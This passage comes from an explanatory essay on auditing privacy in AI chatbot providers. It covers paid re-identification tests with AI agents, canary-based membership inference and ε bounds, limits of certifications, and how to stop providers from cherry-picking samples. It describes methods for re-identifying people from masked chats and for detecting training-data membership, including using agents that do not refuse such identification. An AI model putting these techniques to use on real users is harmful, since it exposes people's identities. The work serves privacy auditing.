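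Human readers miss things too, but the auditor can estimate how many by having two people mark the same chats separately. Suppose the first finds 90 identifiers, the second finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second reader found 80% of the first reader's identifiers, so her 80 are probably about 80% of the total. That would make the total about 100. Together they found 98, so they probably both missed about two. This estimate is too low if they tend to overlook the same identifiers, such as unusual nicknames.

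People who check free text for identifiers also need to know its subject. NIST (2023), the US standards institute, says in its guidance for government agencies that finding identifiers in such text always takes specialist knowledge. To show how free text can undermine the protection of a larger dataset, it cites the Dallas police, who published the names of six people who had complained of sexual assault.

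Even a perfect score would show only that the tool removes what the readers marked. People mostly agree on names and phone numbers but often disagree on details whose sensitivity depends on context. The auditor could therefore limit this test to direct identifiers and have the intruders test contextual details, such as the twin sister and the cello in the hypothetical nurse's letter.

### Paying intruders

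NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls includes an American counterpart to Britain's motivated intruder test. According to myctrl.tools' copy of the entry, *SI-19(8) Motivated Intruder*, such a test specifies the intruders' inside knowledge, computing power, money, data and skills. Privacy Analytics, which sells these tests, also limits working hours and bars testers from using leaked data or contacting people to confirm a guess, according to its *Motivated Intruder Testing*. These rules are reasonable, but real attackers may ignore them, so a pass is evidence only about attackers who follow the same rules.

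For chats, the auditor could recruit users who agree to let strangers try to identify them. The provider would run these users' past chats through its normal masking without knowing which chats were in the test. The strangers would earn money for every correct name and lose some for every wrong one, to discourage wild guesses.

Auditors would need to test with the best current AI agents that have web access, because chats that look safe against last year's agents can be identifiable to newer ones. They would also need agents that don't refuse to identify people. If the only agent tested refuses, a pass shows little, because an attacker can choose a different one. Searching the masked text for leaked secrets isn't enough either. Ko and colleagues argue that privacy tests are incomplete if they check only for direct disclosure, since an agent can work out an identity from details that seem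 harmless.

The auditor knows who the volunteers are, so she can mark every guess right or wrong, which Li could not do. A second team could act as acquaintances and start with a few facts about each volunteer. It would probably identify more people than the strangers do, so a provider that publishes only the strangers' result would leave out the risk from people who already know the user, such as the colleague on the nurse's ward.

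### What 300 failures would prove

Suppose the auditor picks 300 users at random and the intruders can't identify any of them. If these intruders could identify 1% of all users, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the intruders could identify fewer than about 1% of users, which could still be as many as a million people if the provider has 100 million users.

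As a rule of thumb, if all *n* attempts fail, the highest success rate compatible with that result is about 3/*n*. The last column uses $4 per profile, the top of the range that Lermen and colleagues paid.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate still plausible | People per 100 million users | Cost of the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million | $1,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | $12,000 |
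| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 | $1.2 million |

A large provider could afford to run the agents even for the last row, but recruiting 300,000 volunteers would be much harder. A few successes would also quickly raise the upper limit on the plausible re-identification rate. If the intruders named three people out of 300, the best estimate would be 1%, but rates up to about 2.6% would remain plausible.

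The result also depends on what counts as one attempt. If each attempt covers a single chat, the audit measures a rate per chat, which is lower than the risk to a person with many chats. At 0.1% per chat, someone with 75 chats would have about a 7% chance of having at least one traced, if the chances are independent.

Sorting the chats first would help with only part of the problem. Suppose a model picks out the most revealing 1% of chats, and intruders identify who wrote 60 out of a sample of 300 of them. That is 20% of the revealing chats, so this group alone makes about 0.2% of all chats traceable. But even if the intruders failed on all 300 chats sampled from the remaining 99%, 1% of the chats in that group could still be traceable.

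All these limits apply only to intruders as skilled as those in the test and to users like the volunteers. People may be less willing to volunteer if their chats are embarrassing and more willing if they have already published a lot about themselves. The auditor can compare the volunteers' chats with the provider's other chats by length, language and topic and adjust for the differences she finds, but she can't adjust for any that this comparison misses.

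An audit can also report how far an attacker can narrow down a person's identity. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare provider that wants to release summaries of patients' cases. A simulated attacker compares each summary with a database of possible patients, and the method produces a shortlist that includes the right patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist has only three names, the provider can withhold the summary or remove more details. The paper compares this with the approach of Ontario's privacy regulator, which ties release to a risk of 0.09, or about one in 11.

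A shortlist is useful for deciding which chats to leave out of a training set, but it depends on the attacker and database used in the simulation. A long list shows that this attacker couldn't narrow down the candidates, but a better one might.

### Turning canaries into a number

An outsider who extracts what looks like a personal record from a trained model can't tell whether it is real, so auditors test the claim that the model reveals nothing by using artificial records called canaries. They write a large number of canaries, add a random half to the training data and hold back the rest. After training, a membership inference attack guesses which canaries were in the training data. Because both halves come from the same source, the attack can't do well just by recognising a difference in style or date.

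The result can be turned into a value of ε, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy. Let TPR be the share of planted canaries that the attack correctly flags, and FPR the share of held-back canaries that it wrongly flags. For the result that the attack flags a canary, the definition of differential privacy gives

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the attack flags 20% of the planted canaries and 1% of the others, and δ is tiny, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. With ε = 2, the attack could flag at most 7.4% of the planted canaries at the same false alarm rate. If the provider had promised ε = 2, the auditor would have shown that the promise was false, probably because of a mistake in the software.

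An audit can't confirm a provider's claim about ε, the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy, because it only puts a lower limit on ε. If an audit finds that ε is at least 0.1, the true value could be 0.1 or 50. A mathematical proof can provide the upper limit.

The auditor also has to allow for chance. In the traditional version of the test, she trains the model many times with a canary and many times without it. Suppose the test detected the canary in exactly 20% of 1,000 runs with it and falsely detected it in 1% of 1,000 runs without it. She could then claim with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 2.3, mostly because ten false alarms are too few to measure the 1% rate precisely. Training a frontier model 2,000 times for this result would be impractical.

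### Auditing with a single training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, greatly reduced the computation the method requires. They flip a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it in the training data, then train the model once. They score each canary, for example by how much better the model predicts it after training. They guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.

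If the model is differentially private and δ is negligible, each of the auditor's guesses about whether a canary was in the training data can be right with a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 98.2% for ε = 4. If the auditor gets more right than chance could explain at a given ε, the true ε must be higher. Researchers had already tried testing many canaries in one run, but because all the canaries affect the same model, they had no proof that the result was valid until Steinke and colleagues supplied one.

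The number of guesses limits what such an audit can find. With 100 guesses, all of them right, an auditor can conclude with 99% confidence only that ε is at least 2.99, even if the model leaks everything. With 10,000 guesses, 98.2% of them right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 3.87.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, with 5,000 canaries in a dataset of 50,000 images. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to language models, using 1,000 canaries and 100 guesses. The lower limits in the table hold with 95% confidence.

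| Audit | What the auditor could see | Proven upper limit on ε | Lower limit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Every step of training | 1 | 0.7 |
| Image classifier | Every step of training | 2 | 1.2 |
| Image classifier | Every step of training | 4 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier | Every step of training | 8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2, canaries with new tokens | Only the finished model's probabilities | 4 | 1.24 |
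| GPT-2, canaries with random tokens | Only the finished model's probabilities | 4 | 0.13 |

The gaps between the last two columns could mean that the proofs are too cautious or the attacks too weak. At least some of the gap comes from the method, since Steinke and colleagues could establish no more than 2.675 in a simplified calculation with a known limit of 4.38.

The auditors of the image classifier had more power than any outsider would have, because they could watch the training and insert artificial updates into it. When they could insert only ordinary images and see only the finished model, adding more training data made the audit much weaker. This would also weaken an audit of a chatbot, whose training data would far exceed any reasonable number of canaries.

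### Why a weak attack proves little

The last two rows of the table come from the same model, training data and privacy limit, and differ only in the canaries. An auditor who used random tokens as canaries would have found almost no leakage, and might have concluded that almost none existed.

Panda and colleagues made their strongest canaries by ending each one with a token that appears nowhere else in the training data, which makes it easier to tell whether the model has seen the canary. In tests without differential privacy, they tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on conversations in which people describe themselves. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the attack detected 49.6% of the planted canaries with new tokens, compared with 4.2% of random canaries.

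For their main audits, Panda and colleagues trained the model on each canary about 100 times. When they trained it on each one about once, the same kind of audit gave a lower limit of zero, although the proven upper limit was still 4. A model trained on its text only once may therefore pass an audit only because the audit is too insensitive.

Better attacks keep appearing. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports lower bounds on privacy loss several times higher than those from earlier canaries in tests on image models, though the gains were less consistent at the strictest privacy settings. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* describes an attack that raised detection of training data from 20.11% to 32.00% at a 1% false alarm rate. Both rates are for the same existing language model, so anyone who had judged its privacy by the older attack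 would have overestimated it.

Outside auditors are most likely to use weak attacks where they have the least access. *UniAud* (2025) observes that one-run audits need less computation but are less able to detect leaks, and that this undermines trust in systems with little transparency, where reliable auditing matters most.

The strongest canaries are unrealistic because they use tokens that don't exist, which no user would type. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model that has no access to the private data to write unusual but mostly readable text. The team at Google planted 3,000 such texts among company emails and tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, on the mixture. These canaries gave stronger results than earlier kinds, both for detecting that a text was in the data and for recovering its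 last few words.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the same training run that produces the released model, so that the audit covers the model people will use. This does some damage to the training data. With ten copies of each, the canaries replaced 6.4% of the emails. The researchers chose that share to get clear results, and a company would probably use a smaller one.

The researchers also tested synthetic data, which some providers use in place of real chats. They had the tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those emails, and looked for the original canaries in it. They recovered parts of some canaries, though the synthetic emails leaked considerably less than the tuned model. A provider that trains only on synthetic chats would therefore still need an audit.

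### Planting canaries without the provider's help

An auditor might not need the provider's permission to plant canaries. She could write 1,000 invented chats, flip a coin for each one, and type the chosen half into ordinary accounts with the training setting on. This would test everything that happens to a chat, including masking, and would require only public access. But a chat window doesn't show the probabilities that the attack needs. The bigger problem is that a provider may select few chats for training. If it selected one in 1,000, there would be about a 60% chance that it used none of her 500, so finding nothing would mean very little.

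An auditor can't plant canaries in a model's training data after the model has been released. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes comparing texts that were in the training data with texts that weren't, then correcting for other differences between the two groups. The paper likens planting canaries to a randomised trial, and its own method to an observational study. As in an observational study, the correction has to rule out every other reason the model might respond differently to the two groups. To audit chats this way, the auditor would also need the provider to say truthfully which ones it trained on.

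### What existing checks cover

Most of the outside checks that companies already pay for cover how they manage data. ISO 27001 certifies a company's system for managing security risks. The current version includes data masking among its controls but doesn't set a minimum share of identifying details that masking must catch. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against a set of criteria. Only the security criteria are compulsory, so a report may not cover privacy. Both checks can provide useful evidence about who can open the account logs, but neither requires anyone to try to identify a user from a masked chat.

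Regulators sometimes order outside assessments of a company's privacy programme. In 2011 and 2012 the FTC required Google and Facebook to undergo them every two years for 20 years. Such assessments may catch little. In its assessment of Facebook, the accounting firm PwC found that the company's privacy controls worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017, but during that time Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. An assessor who mainly checks whether a company follows its own procedures can easily miss what happens to data after it leaves the company.

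Some providers publish privacy tests of their own models. Google's reports on PaLM 2 and Gemini describe tests with thousands of canaries made of random tokens. Panda and colleagues say developers take such tests as evidence that their models memorise little, but argue that the canaries are too weak to support that conclusion. Google also searched Gemma's memorised output for personal details, which is closer to what users care about, but it was again testing its own model.

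NIST's guidance goes further than any of these on method. Under its process, an organisation sets an acceptable risk, removes identifiers, measures the remaining risk and starts again if it is too high. NIST also asks organisations to state their goal, for example that nobody can be re-identified, that only a few people can, or that only unusual people can. A provider that published its goal would tell the public far more than one that only described its data as "de-identified". NIST recommends avoiding the word "anonymization" because no technical mechanism can ensure that nobody will ever re-identify the data.

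*De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023) is guidance for government data, and following it doesn't earn a certificate. It also cautions that some tools that merely mask personal information don't do enough to de-identify it. For formal guarantees, NIST has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST says that a software vendor may promise to make re-identification impossible, and that the guidelines should help organisations judge such claims consistently.

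It is unclear whether any provider has published an independent re-identification test of its masked chats. Anthropic came close when it had specialists at Imperial College London test its Insights tool, but they worked with descriptions of groups of chats, which are much safer than the chats themselves. Li's attack on Anthropic's interviews used actual transcripts, but Anthropic hadn't commissioned it.

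### Auditors would read private chats

An audit of masking has to show strangers users' original chats, including the names. Users lose some privacy as a result, and they would have good reason to object if the auditors' security were poor. But a few thousand chats would be enough for a useful first measurement of recall, which is a small number compared with what companies already show to people. OpenAI, for example, has hired hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations.

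The other tests need less access to users' original chats, because canaries contain nobody's private information and intruders can work on chats from volunteers. An auditor who does need originals could read them in what NIST calls a physical enclave, a room with a computer that isn't connected to any network. In its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI set up a machine on which the publishers' experts could inspect training data, which suggests that providers can arrange something similar.

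Using volunteers doesn't completely solve the problem. The nurse can agree to a test of her own chats, but her twin sister, who appears in them, hasn't agreed. The intruders should therefore report names only to the auditor and destroy their notes afterwards.

### Results go out of date

Even if no AI agent in 2026 can identify the person behind a masked chat, a newer agent may be able to by 2028. New information can also make identification possible, and NIST warns that an expert's assurance may no longer hold once additional data appear.

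An auditor should date the result and repeat the test. Keeping the same sample of masked chats and giving it to new agents every year would show how quickly the risk is rising. British companies that rely on data being anonymous already have to do something similar. According to Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*, the regulator expects them to review their assessment periodically and to watch for new technology and newly public datasets. Repeating the test is less helpful for chats that have already left the company, since nobody can mask them again.

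Proofs of differential privacy don't go out of date in this way, but whenever the provider changes its software, an auditor would still need to check again that it does what the proof assumes.

### The provider could choose the sample

If the provider chooses which chats the auditor sees, it can choose harmless ones. It can also mask the auditor's copies more thoroughly than its own, as OpenAI probably did with the chats it first gave the publishers. The auditor should therefore copy chats from the files used in the training run.

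To prevent hand-picking, the provider can first give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list of chats, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. After receiving it, the auditor draws the random numbers that select the sample. If the provider then replaces an unfavorable chat, the list will no longer match the fingerprint.

The provider could still leave awkward chats off the list from the start. An auditor can try to catch this by planting chats. Suppose the auditor has typed 60 revealing chats into ordinary accounts beforehand, and the provider has removed 5% of all such chats at random. The chance that at least one of the 60 is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The test works for the main log, which should contain every chat that users haven't deleted. It works less well for a training set, because the provider can say it didn't select the missing chats.
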